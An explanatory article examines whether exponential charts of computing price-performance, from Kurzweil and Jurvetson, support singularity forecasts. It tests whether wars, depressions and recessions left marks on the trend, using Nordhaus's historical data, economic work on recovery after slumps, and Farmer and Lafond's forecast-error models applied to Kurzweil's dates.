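# Exponential trend charts as evidence for a technological singularity, and whether the trends survive setbacks

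## What is the chart, and what is argued from it?

The price-performance of computing is the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys, usually measured in calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar. It has risen for more than a century, and plotted on a logarithmic scale it forms a nearly straight line. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil published the best-known chart of it in 1999, and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson has since extended it several times. Both men take the chart as evidence that technical progress stays on trend whatever happens to the economy. Kurzweil also uses it to predict a date for the technological singularity, a hypothesised point at which technical progress becomes so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction. Most versions of that idea involve artificial intelligence (AI) improving AI.

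### Exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, is then constant. Suppose that a dollar buys one calculation per second today and that the figure doubles every two years. Ten years bring five doublings, and so 32 calculations per second; forty years bring twenty doublings and about a million. An ordinary axis handles such numbers badly, because an axis tall enough for the last value squashes all the others into the baseline. On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Each of those steps is an order of magnitude, a factor of ten. Here is the same example on two axes, each a metre high:

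| Year | Calculations per second per dollar | Height on an ordinary axis | Height on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 mm | 0 cm |
| 10 | 32 | 0.03 mm | 25 cm |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1 mm | 50 cm |
| 30 | 32,768 | 3 cm | 75 cm |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 100 cm | 100 cm |

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) uses this contrast to explain why exponential technologies take people by surprise. In the 1980s the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and the public did not notice. Everybody noticed a decade later when it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same length of time, although both increases cover the same distance on a logarithmic axis.

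A straight line on such an axis means a constant growth rate. Our World in Data's *Moore's Law* makes this point about a graph that Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, drew in 1965. Moore counted the components on a chip. He had only a handful of data points, and expected the trend to last at least ten more years. He first estimated that the count doubled every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, which is Moore's law in the strict sense.

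The logarithmic scale makes long histories readable by shrinking anything small relative to the whole range, including delays. If progress in the example stopped for two years and then resumed at the old pace, a dollar would buy half as much at every later date as it would have otherwise, but the line would be only 5 cm lower on the metre-high axis. This is a level shift, a lasting displacement of a trend line after which growth continues at the old rate, and it is easy to miss among scattered dots.

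### From Kurzweil's chart to Jurvetson's

Kurzweil's chart appeared in his books *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). It plots the computing speed that $1,000 buys, in constant dollars, rather than Moore's component counts. Each dot is one of 49 well-known calculators and computers of the twentieth century. The series starts with the tabulating equipment used in the 1890 US census and ends with the personal computer on which Kurzweil dictated his 2001 essay. It also includes a relay-based machine used in wartime codebreaking and the vacuum-tube computer that the broadcaster CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election.

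The machines belong to five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays (switches that an electric current opens and closes), vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Moore's law concerns only integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, in which growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a limit. But he argues that each time one technology neared its limit, another took over, and that the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential. This is the main reason to prefer his chart to Moore's, since a trend that continued after four technologies were replaced may well continue after integrated circuits are replaced too.

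The line is straighter in some versions of the chart than in others. In 2001 Kurzweil found that his data points curved upward even on a logarithmic axis. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time he wrote. He called this double exponential growth, meaning that the exponential rate itself rises exponentially. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) instead describes a "roughly straight line", with a doubling about every sixteen months and an 11,200-fold gain since 2005. The difference matters to forecasters because doubling every sixteen months gives a gain of about 33,000-fold over twenty years, while doubling every twelve months gives a million-fold gain.

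Others who have plotted such data also disagree about this. The LessWrong post *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* extends Kurzweil's plot to 2023 with a recent AMD graphics card, and rejects estimates of a two-to-three-year doubling time as a guide to the future. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* describes a less regular trend, based on the researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's analysis of a separate dataset. They found a tenfold gain every 5.6 years when they counted simple instructions and every 7.7 years when they counted arithmetic on decimal numbers, which means doubling times of about 1.7 and 2.3 years. They also found a slowdown in the 1970s and 1980s, similar to the economist William Nordhaus's earlier finding. So the general climb does not depend on Kurzweil's choice of machines, though its smoothness may.

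Jurvetson brought the chart to a wider audience of investors and engineers. His post *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) describes each dot as the best price-performance of its day. His update *Moore's Law over 120 Years* (2016) added seven dots, all Nvidia graphics processors, which suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations in parallel. The December 2024 version covers 128 years and a gain of 10^21 (a billion trillion), which is about 70 doublings, or one every 22 months on average. The newest dots shift from graphics processors to chips designed only for neural networks. The dot at the top right, an analog chip from the company Mythic, is a forecast for 2026.

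Kurzweil shortened his own chart in the 2024 version, starting it in 1939 to compare only programmable computers. He relies on approximations for his claim that the trend reaches back to the 1880s. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), he says performance rose from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar for the Z2, a relay computer by the German engineer Konrad Zuse, to half a trillion for a recent Nvidia chip, a 75-quadrillion-fold gain (7.5 × 10^16). The shorter chart is a better-controlled comparison, but it starts too late to cover the First World War and the crash of 1929.

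The chart shows only record-setting machines and, by Jurvetson's account, leaves out thousands of lesser ones. A line through records can flatten but never fall, so a bad decade would appear as a longer wait for the next record. The meaning of "calculation" also changes. From 2000 onward, Kurzweil's 2001 projection counts neural network operations, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, and he equated that change with about six years of progress. Both points make little difference to a gain of 21 orders of magnitude, but they could matter in a dispute about setbacks that last only a few years.

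### The argument in six steps

Neither man sets the case out as a single proof. Assembled from their books, talks and posts, and carried to its full length, it runs as follows:

1. Computing power per constant dollar has grown exponentially, or faster, for more than a century.
2. Depressions, recessions and world wars did not bend the line.
3. A pause in funding will therefore not matter either.
4. Cheap computing power brings machine intelligence.
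5. The singularity therefore has a foreseeable date.
6. It cannot be avoided.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are claims of fact and the rest are inferences from them.

Jurvetson made the case for step 2 during a recession, in an October 2009 talk to students preserved in Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology*. He saw no link between the chart and the economy, and called the pace of innovation "exogenous to the economy", economists' term for what comes from outside the system they are describing. He grants that computer companies' revenues and profits swing wildly, but his claim is only about the frontier. Kurzweil made much the same argument to Lev-Ram (2017) in *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn't Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*. He said that the wars of the twentieth century and the slump of the 1930s did not change the "very smooth trajectories" of technology,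 and that decisions in Washington and other capitals have no impact on the basic trends.

Step 3 relies on a loose analogy. A funding pause by definition cuts the budget for a particular technology, which a depression may not do. The step also fits poorly with Kurzweil's own growth equations, which include a term for spending on computation.

On step 4, Kurzweil is more careful than many of his readers. In 2001 he called hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition", since a machine also needs the "software of intelligence". He says much the same in the TWiT interview, where he argues that large language models would not exist without the gains in computation, but that better software also contributed. He still uses the chart to set a date. In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, transcribed on the LifeArchitect page *Ray Kurzweil*, he says he used these data in 1999 to predict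 human-level machine intelligence by 2029. To get from computation per dollar to human-level intelligence, he needs an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, so the date depends on that estimate as well as on the trend line.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil repeats his earlier predictions of human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity around 2045, and says the world is on schedule.

On step 6, the critical account *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) attributes to Kurzweil the view that the trend proves the singularity "not just likely but inevitable". That is fair about the singularity's arrival, but he does not regard a good outcome as guaranteed. He concedes in his 2024 book that humanity may not survive if it fails to meet the dangers on the way. Jurvetson draws a much more modest conclusion, that the best assumption for business planning is that the trend will last another 20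 years. A reader can accept his conclusion and still reject steps 5 and 6.

### What the singularity is, and what transformative AI is

The word "singularity" has several meanings, and the forecast depends on which one is meant. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, traces the word's popularity to a 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who expected machines more intelligent than humans to drive progress ever faster, until existing models of the world no longer applied. Kurzweil also expects people to merge with their machines. He predicts that by 2045 people will have connected their brains to AI and multiplied their intelligence a millionfold. He uses the word as a metaphor for a change that present-day minds cannot grasp, and says that rates of change will stay finite, unlike in the mathematical singularity from which the name comes.

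Technology executives now use the term "singularity" more freely. Kahn reports that Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors in August 2026 that the world had entered the singularity on January 1. Their evidence was that Stripe's new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year, and that its median new customer earned 50% more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also say that the singularity has begun, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says humanity is in its "foothills".

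Figures of that kind bear more directly on transformative AI, which means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition requires a large effect, but not machines that redesign themselves, a merger with human brains, or a pace that nobody can follow. If AI remade most industries over thirty years while people understood and predicted each stage, that would be transformative AI without a singularity. Human-level AI is a third milestone, defined by what a machine can do, and Kurzweil places it sixteen years before the singularity. Evidence that one of these milestones is close therefore does not establish when the others will happen.

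### Kinds of setback

"Setback" is just as broad a word, and the events it covers interrupt progress at different points.

A recession lowers income and spending across the economy, and may or may not reduce research budgets. A stock market crash makes it harder for companies to raise money, though those with cash or steady revenue can carry on. When the internet and telecommunications boom collapsed after 2000, companies lost more than two trillion dollars in market value, but Kurzweil says adoption of the technologies continued smoothly.

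A fall in AI investment is narrower than either and hits AI developers harder. It can happen in a healthy economy if investors stop expecting returns. In the Computer History Museum's *Is Today's AI Boom Different?*, the entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan predicts that the present boom will end this way, with dire consequences for society as a whole.

During a shortage of chips or electric power, buyers have money but cannot buy all they need, so they wait or pay more. Paying more lowers the price-performance they get. In a deliberate halt, the money and machines remain in place, but a law, a treaty or a developer's own decision forbids using them for certain work.

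Step 2 relies on a history of depressions, recessions and wars. That history is direct evidence about general economic slumps, weaker evidence about an investment bust in one industry, and hardly any evidence about a deliberate halt, because the chart contains no example of one.

Another difficulty is that the vertical axis measures computation per dollar but not the number of dollars spent. The computing power a laboratory can buy is computation per dollar multiplied by its budget. If the budget halves while computation per dollar doubles, the laboratory can buy the same amount as before, even though the line on the chart keeps rising at its usual rate.

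## Did the Depression and the world wars leave no mark on computing?

In a 2009 talk transcribed by Stanford eCorner, Jurvetson told students that the Great Depression, the recessions and both world wars had "no meaningful impact" on the pace of innovation. His chart gives this claim little support, because a real setback could be too small to see on it, and it includes too few machines from those years to show one reliably.

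### How large a setback would show?

The 2024 version of the chart climbs 21 orders of magnitude in 128 years, which is 21 ÷ 128 = 0.164 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling about every 1.8 years. If all progress had stopped for three years and then resumed at the old pace, the line would run 3 × 0.164 = 0.49 orders of magnitude lower from then on. A dollar would buy about a third as much computing as it would have otherwise, but the line would be lower by only about 2% of the chart's total height. Each tick on the vertical axis in steve.blog's *the moores law update for 128 years* (2024), on Jurvetson's own site, stands for a factor of 100, so the drop would take up about a quarter of the space between two ticks.

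The steepness of the line makes no difference to that percentage. The line runs from one corner of the chart to the other, so a freeze of a given length always costs that many 128ths of the height:

| Length of a complete freeze | Orders of magnitude lost | A dollar buys less by a factor of | Share of the chart's height | Delay to every later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.16 | 1.5 | 0.8% | 1 year |
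| 3 years | 0.49 | 3.1 | 2.3% | 3 years |
| 5 years | 0.82 | 6.6 | 3.9% | 5 years |
| 10 years | 1.64 | 44 | 7.8% | 10 years |

A complete freeze is an extreme case, but six years at half speed would have the same effect as three years at a standstill.

The last column matters most to a forecaster. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil calculates that $1,000 will buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023 and that of the whole human race around 2049. A three-year freeze would move those dates to 2026 and 2052. A forecaster can ignore that shift when predicting whether computing will become vastly cheaper, but not when predicting the date, which is what Kurzweil uses the chart to do.

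### What Nordhaus measured

The most careful work on the early decades is *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. It covers the prices and performance of 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. For the years 1945 to 1961, Nordhaus relied mainly on US Army technical manuals, and for later machines on published studies and datasets. Nobody had published reliable figures for the period before 1945, so he and his colleague Eric Weese assembled their own from historical sources. They found 32 technologies from before 1940, but Nordhaus considers the data reasonably reliable for only 12.

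His unit of computing power is a person with a pencil who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. For the earliest machines he starts from the time they took to add, since adding was practically all they did. He converts this into computing power with a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

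The numerator estimates the information one operation delivers, and the denominator is the average time per operation when additions outnumber multiplications seven to one. He uses a more detailed formula, which Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation had calibrated on actual performance, for machines from the Second World War to about 1975, and standard test programs for later machines. The cost of computing combines a yearly charge for the machine with the cost of operating it, assuming it runs 2,000 hours a year.

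The abstract puts the total gain since hand calculation at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the measure. The results section gives slightly different figures: about 2 trillion for raw speed, 7 trillion for computation per constant dollar, and 73 trillion for computation relative to the cost of labour. The 7 trillion figure is the one to compare with Kurzweil's chart.

Almost all of this gain came after the war. Nordhaus fitted a line to the logarithm of cost and let its slope change every ten years from 1945. The right-hand column below comes from the formula that Kurzweil fitted to his own data in 2005, in which $1,000 buys 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11) calculations per second:

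| Period | Fall in cost per year (Nordhaus, logarithmic rate) | Time for the cost to halve | Doubling time on Kurzweil's curve, near mid-period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years | 3.2 years (in 1920) |
| 1945–55 | 45.1% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–65 | 42.5% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–75 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–85 | 21.6% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
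| 1985–95 | 74.3% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Kurzweil's curve accelerates gently throughout, but Nordhaus's growth rates jump in 1945, drift downward for forty years and jump again. His pre-war rate of 0.6% is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When he estimated the year of the first jump from the data, 1944 fit best, though the neighbouring years fit nearly as well. In his abstract, he calls this first jump "a major break in the trend around World War II".

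Nordhaus's figures changed little between the 2001 draft and the published article, although they look different. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) reported perhaps a tenfold gain in the whole century before the war, and growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. The published article gives 45% a year since 1945, but this is a logarithmic rate, equal to ordinary growth of about 57% a year. The article also includes the tenfold gain, as roughly the gap between a skilled clerk and the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. Spread over a century, that gain is 2.3% a year, just inside the margin of error around the estimate of 0.6%.

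Nordhaus stops relying on addition time alone at about 1944, so the jump at the break might come from the change of measure. However, when he compared his index with addition speed alone for machines from 1900 to 1978, the two grew at nearly the same rate.

### The war sped computing up

"No meaningful impact" can mean that the wars did no harm, or that they had no effect at all. The break Nordhaus found is compatible with the Second World War having done no harm, but hard to reconcile with it having had no effect. If he is right, the steep line that Kurzweil and Jurvetson extrapolate started during the war or just after it.

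Moravec, whose data Kurzweil used, also saw a change, writing in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998) that the pace "quickened with the appearance of electronic computers during the war". He estimated a thousandfold gain over manual methods from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold gain over the next forty years, so the average slope of his logarithmic chart doubled in the second period.

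Wartime governments paid for two of the machines behind the change. The British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park used Colossus, an electronic machine, to decipher German messages. The textbook chapter *Historical Perspective* dates it to 1943. The US Army commissioned ENIAC to calculate the paths of shells. The Computer History Museum's visitor's guide, *Revolution* (2024), describes a machine with 18,000 vacuum tubes that took several days to program, and dates it to 1946, so ENIAC came too late to help win the war.

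The two machines had very different influence afterwards. Britain kept Colossus secret until 1970, and according to *Historical Perspective* the group that built it had little effect on the country's commercial computers. A chart of record machines cannot show this difference, because it plots a secret machine that nobody could buy or copy in the same way as any other.

It is less clear how much of the acceleration the war caused. Several of the crucial machines owed little or nothing to military budgets. Bell Labs had a relay calculator in 1939, and John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry built an electronic one at an Iowa college by 1942. In Germany, Konrad Zuse had a design for a programmable computer, but the government would not fund research that took more than two years because officials expected to have won the war by then. The war therefore delayed Zuse's work while it funded that of other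 computer pioneers. A chart of the world's best machines doesn't show this delay.

Peacetime research would probably have produced electronic computers anyway, as a defender of the chart could argue, but perhaps some years after 1944. If military demand brought the steep part of the line forward by even five years, then outside events do affect the dates, which Kurzweil and Jurvetson deny. Still, wartime spending alone cannot explain the acceleration, which continued for decades after the war.

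### Hardly any dots

The case of the Depression and the First World War is different. The data are too thin to show much of anything.

The appendix to Nordhaus's 2002 draft of *The Progress of Computing* lists the machines one by one, with a price for each unit of computing power. None of the machines on the list dates from 1912 to 1918, so the First World War has no observations at all. Two date from 1930 to 1937. Here are some of the entries, with the cost expressed as a multiple of the best machine of 1907:

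| Year | Machine | Cost of computing (1907 Adding Tabulator = 1) | A new record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1874 | Odhner calculator | 4.0 | yes |
| 1902 | Automatic Tabulator | 2.8 | yes |
| 1907 | Adding Tabulator | 1.0 | yes |
| 1933 | IBM Type 601 | 2.8 | no |
| 1935 | Marchant Model M | 10.4 | no |
| 1939 | Zuse Z2 | 11.7 | no |
| 1941 | Zuse Z3 | 1.5 | no |
| 1942 | Atanasoff–Berry Computer | 0.36 | yes |
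| 1943 | Colossus | 0.13 | yes |

On these figures, an electromechanical tabulating machine from 1907 held the record for 35 years, through the First World War, the boom of the 1920s, the crash and all of the Depression.

The record had already stood for 22 years when the stock market crashed, so the stall is not evidence that the Depression held computing back. By Nordhaus's count, manufacturers made about 120,000 calculating devices between 1901 and 1910 and 780,000 in the following decade, which included the First World War. They sold far more machines without making computation cheaper. But the Depression doesn't support Jurvetson's case either, because the trend line was already flat and a slump could not visibly bend it.

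How flat the line was depends heavily on whose data one uses. Kurzweil's fitted formula implies that computing per dollar improved about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, while Moravec gives a thousandfold gain. AI Impacts uses another dataset, derived largely from Moravec's, and finds a tenfold gain every 20 years, or a hundredfold in forty, but calls growth before the 1940s "ambiguous and small". Nordhaus gives a tenfold gain in a century. These estimates are not independent. Kurzweil's source list, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations*, includes Moravec's data. Nordhaus also started from Moravec's data, but he found that some of the figures were wrong and went back to original sources. That is a reason to prefer his numbers, though he warns that everything before 1945 is subject to large errors.

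The errors are about as large as the setbacks in question. Estimates of a single early machine's speed differ by up to a factor of three, as large as the loss from a three-year freeze in the first table. Machines also vary around the trend. In the 2002 draft's regression on all 187 of its devices, a typical machine lies a factor of about 3.5 above or below the fitted line. That scatter could mask even a freeze of several years if the data include only a few machines from the period.

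Plotting only the record-holders makes the trend look even smoother. It leaves out machines like the Harvard Mark I of 1944, which by Nordhaus's figures computed at 17 times the cost of the 1907 tabulator. It also leaves long gaps between dots, which readers fill in with a straight line. They then see steady progress even if ten years without improvement were followed by a sudden jump.

The choice of starting point also affects the slope. Kurzweil labels his 2024 chart the "best achieved" price-performance, but its first machine, Zuse's Z2 of 1939, was almost twelve times worse value than a machine from 1907, by Nordhaus's estimates. A line that begins with the Z2 therefore starts low and climbs more steeply than a line through the best machines of any kind.

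The dot for Mythic's chip, at the other end of Jurvetson's chart, is a forecast, so no setback could have affected it. According to steve.blog, it shows what would happen if the company moved its design from an old 40-nanometre manufacturing process to a newer one. Such a projection assumes that the money and the factory will be available.

### Return, level shift or lower slope

After an interruption, a trend can do three things. It can grow faster than usual for a while until it is back on the old line. It can resume its old growth rate from a lower position, which is a level shift. Or it can continue at a lower slope, so that it falls further behind every year. Someone who says that a trend "survived" a shock might mean any of these, but they have different consequences for a date. Take a milestone that was 30 or 60 years away when a three-year freeze began:

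| What happens after the freeze | Milestone due in 30 years arrives after | Milestone due in 60 years arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| Return: growth 50% faster for six years, then normal | 30 years | 60 years |
| Level shift: normal growth at once | 33 years | 63 years |
| Lower slope: growth 10% slower for good | 36 years | 70 years |

All three lines would still look nearly straight on a chart that spans 21 orders of magnitude.

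Jurvetson's talk gives a reason to expect a recovery. He said that university laboratories keep working through a recession, and that companies may afterwards find both "pent-up demand" and a stock of unused inventions. If so, new products can arrive in a rush.

Computing may once have fallen behind its trend and then caught up. The fall in costs slowed to 36% a year in 1965–75 and 22% in 1975–85, and then sped up to 74%. Nordhaus's rates average 44% a year from 1945 to 1995, almost exactly the rate of the first post-war decade. By 1995, costs were almost back to where the trend of the late 1940s and early 1950s would have put them, though in 1985 they had been nearly eight years behind it. Nordhaus could not establish the timing or the cause of the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s.

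Kurzweil's equations point to a level shift. In his simplest model, computing power V is proportional to accumulated knowledge W, and the rate at which knowledge grows is proportional to computing power, so dW/dt = cW. Growth is exponential because better computers help people design better computers. If the process stopped for three years, knowledge would stay constant and then resume growing at its old percentage rate. It would remain three years behind its original path, because its growth depends only on the current value of W.

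Kurzweil's fuller model adds the resources that society spends on computing, N, which also grow exponentially, so that dW/dt = cNW. The logarithm of W is then proportional to total spending to date. If spending dips and later returns to its old path, the lost spending is never made up, and the line on the logarithmic chart stays lower by a fixed amount. The delay in years shrinks, because growth in this model keeps accelerating and covers that fixed distance ever faster. If spending never returns to its old path, the gap on the chart keeps widening. Kurzweil's argument therefore depends on the economy recovering completely, which he claims it does.

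### Do economies "snap back"?

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* describes recessions, including the Great Depression, as a fairly weak cycle on top of exponential growth, and says that after each one the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been without the slump. Economists have tested this idea at length, and it does not hold as a general rule.

Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser started the modern debate with *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series* (1982). They compared two descriptions of an economy. In one, output fluctuates around a fixed trend line and returns to it after every shock. In the other, each year's growth starts from wherever output is, so a bad year lowers the whole future path. Forecasters of technology costs have since borrowed this second description, called a random walk with drift. Nelson and Plosser could not reject it for 13 of the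 14 long-run annual US series they examined, which included output, employment, wages and prices. The exception was the unemployment rate.

Failing to reject a hypothesis does not prove it, and tests like theirs cannot easily distinguish a permanent shift from a very slow return to trend. In the best-known reply, *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (1989), Pierre Perron showed that most of the same series do fluctuate around a stable trend if one allows for a single break at the crash of 1929. This result supports Kurzweil on ordinary recessions, but it depends on treating the Depression, his chief example, as the exception.

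Later evidence from other countries weakens his case further. Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena, in *Growth Dynamics: The Myth of Economic Recovery* (2008), tracked output in 190 countries after financial and political crises. After a banking or currency crisis, the typical country resumed growing but had regained very little of the lost output even ten years later. Output rebounded partly after civil wars, but the usual pattern in their data is the level shift.

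The American recovery from the Depression is the case that fits Kurzweil's argument best. Output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, passed its 1929 level again by 1937, and returned to its pre-crash growth path by about 1942. Christina Romer's *What Ended the Great Depression?* (1992) attributes nearly all of the recovery before 1942 to a growing money supply, fed by gold flowing into the country. It concludes that the recovery depended on policy and events abroad, and that the economy's own tendency to correct itself played little part.

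An economy can suffer a permanent loss while one of its industries carries on as before, so this evidence doesn't directly show what computing does after a slump. But we can't take a full return to the old trend line for granted and then use that line to predict dates.

### The best defence of the chart

The best reply to these objections is that computing power grew so much over the century that no plausible error affects the main point. If Nordhaus's early figures are wrong by a factor of three, the 7-trillionfold gain becomes about 2-trillionfold or 20-trillionfold. He also checked the chain of measurements from end to end. A colleague had an ordinary personal computer perform 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions, which took 60 and 315 seconds respectively. By Moravec's formula, that made it 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil. Nordhaus's index, which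 links several measures across the decades, had given a figure of 410 billion for the same machine.

The defence is stronger still if it is based only on the period since 1945, when machines are plentiful. Even in the slowest decade, the cost of computing halved about every three years. The United States went through some ten recessions between 1945 and 2006, and the industry replaced its basic technology more than once, but none of this stopped the fall in cost long enough to show in the ten-year averages.

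The financial crisis of 2008 provides a more recent test. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's series to 2022 with newer test results and chip prices, and also considered graphics processors and cloud services. They found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, when the decline slowed. They chose 2005 and 2015 in advance as the years in which the slope could change, so the average for the decade would hide a dip of a year or two around 2008. Still, they found no general slowdown in the decade with the worst recession since the 1930s, and the later slowdown began during an economic expansion.

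## How well have such extrapolations predicted?

The trend in computing has survived every recession since 1945, but predicting dates from it also requires the slope to stay the same. One way to test such predictions is to extend the trend using only the data available in some past year, then compare the result with what happened. Two researchers at Oxford have done this for dozens of technologies. Kurzweil's forecasts from 1999 and 2005 are now old enough for a similar test.

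### Moore's law as a random walk

The usual method is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost and extend it, which treats each year's departure from the line as passing noise. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a random walk with drift instead, the same description of shocks that Nelson and Plosser applied to national output. In its simplest form the model is

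y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, μ (the drift) is the average yearly change in y, and n(t) is the random shock in year t, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation K. Shocks in this model are permanent, so they add up over the years.

To forecast τ years ahead, one takes today's value and adds τ times the average yearly change over the last m years. The forecast can miss because new shocks accumulate, and also because the estimate of the drift was wrong to begin with. Together these give

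variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term stands for the accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m term for the error in the drift, which the forecaster repeats every year. With a 37-year record, the shocks matter more for horizons up to 37 years, and the drift error matters more beyond that.

Real costs were less predictable than this. A year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another, so Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock, θ, spill over into the following year:

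variance of the error = K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] ÷ (1 + θ²)

With θ = 0.63, which best matched the observed errors, the variance at long horizons is nearly twice as large as in the simple formula.

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They tested the model by hindcasting, which means using earlier data to forecast later costs that are already known. For every possible starting year, they used only the latest six years of costs to forecast up to 20 years ahead, then recorded the errors. Many of the 6,391 resulting forecasts overlapped, which would have made ordinary significance tests misleading, so the researchers simulated thousands of artificial datasets from the model to see how large the errors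 should be if the model were true.

The model did well. Its errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicts, and after rescaling, they followed the same distribution across very different technologies. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no detectable bias, but further out, where data are scarcer, progress was slightly slower than predicted. Longer records also gave better forecasts, which suggests that older data remain useful for estimating the trend. This is good evidence for Jurvetson's advice to plan on the trend continuing. But the technologies that improve fastest also have the largest shocks, and computing hardware ranks near the top in both.

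### From error bands to arrival dates

The transistor series covers 38 years, so m = 37, with μ = −0.50 and K = 0.24. Five years ahead, the expected change in y is 5 × −0.50 = −2.5. Since e^2.5 is about 12, a dollar should buy 12 times as many transistors. The longer formula gives a variance of 0.24² × 9.75 = 0.56, so the standard deviation is 0.75. The usual 95% band extends two standard deviations either way, which means multiplying or dividing the forecast by e^1.5, or about 4.5. Twenty years ahead, the expected gain is 22,000-fold, the standard deviation is 1.81, and the band is a factor of 37 either way.

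To get dates, suppose that some milestone needs exactly that 22,000-fold gain. The early end of the range is the year by which there is a 2.5% chance that transistors have become cheap enough, and the late end is the year by which the chance is 97.5%. The same calculation for DRAM, the main working memory of computers, uses μ = −0.45 and K = 0.38:

| | Transistors | DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain after 5 years | 12-fold | 9-fold |
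| 95% range | 2.7 to 55-fold | 0.9 to 100-fold |
| Expected gain after 20 years | 22,000-fold | 8,100-fold |
| 95% range | 590 to 820,000-fold | 25 to 2.6 million-fold |
| A milestone expected in 5 years arrives after | 3 to 9 years | 2 to 16 years |
| A milestone expected in 20 years arrives after | 14 to 30 years | 11 to 42 years |

The ranges extend further on the late side because the uncertainty grows with time. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil forecast the singularity for 2045, 40 years ahead. With the transistor figures, a hardware milestone expected in 40 years arrives after 30 to 55 years, so the forecast becomes 2035 to 2060. This range reflects only the uncertainty about cost, and whatever else a singularity requires would add more.

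The calculation also assumes that the drift never changes. If the rate of improvement in transistors permanently halved, the gain after 20 years would be about 150-fold. Under the model, the chance of a gain that small is well under 1%. But the rate of improvement in computing has changed that much before. In Nordhaus's data, the yearly fall in cost halved between the first post-war decade and 1975–85, then more than tripled. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found that by early 2017 a tenfold gain in price-performance was taking some 10 to 16 years, compared with less than five at the transistor drift rate.

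Farmer and Lafond acknowledge such breaks, but argue that the 53 histories contain several, that their measured errors include the effects, and that forecasting worked anyway. This argument is reasonable for ordinary breaks, but it can't cover events that are rare or absent in the histories, such as a worldwide ban. Their selection of technologies also favors the result, because they dropped 13 that did not clearly improve over the full record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to leave out.

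### Kurzweil's forecast for 2023

Kurzweil sets timing as the standard for his own predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he says he began studying rates of change because technology businesses so often fail by launching at the wrong time, even when they build what they intended.

Kurzweil's clearest hardware forecast, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, is that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. His 2024 book lists the machines that held the record for price-performance. *Halfway to the Singularity* (Letters from Prometheus, 2025) reports that the last machine on the list, Google's 2023 TPU v5e chip, falls two orders of magnitude short of the forecast.

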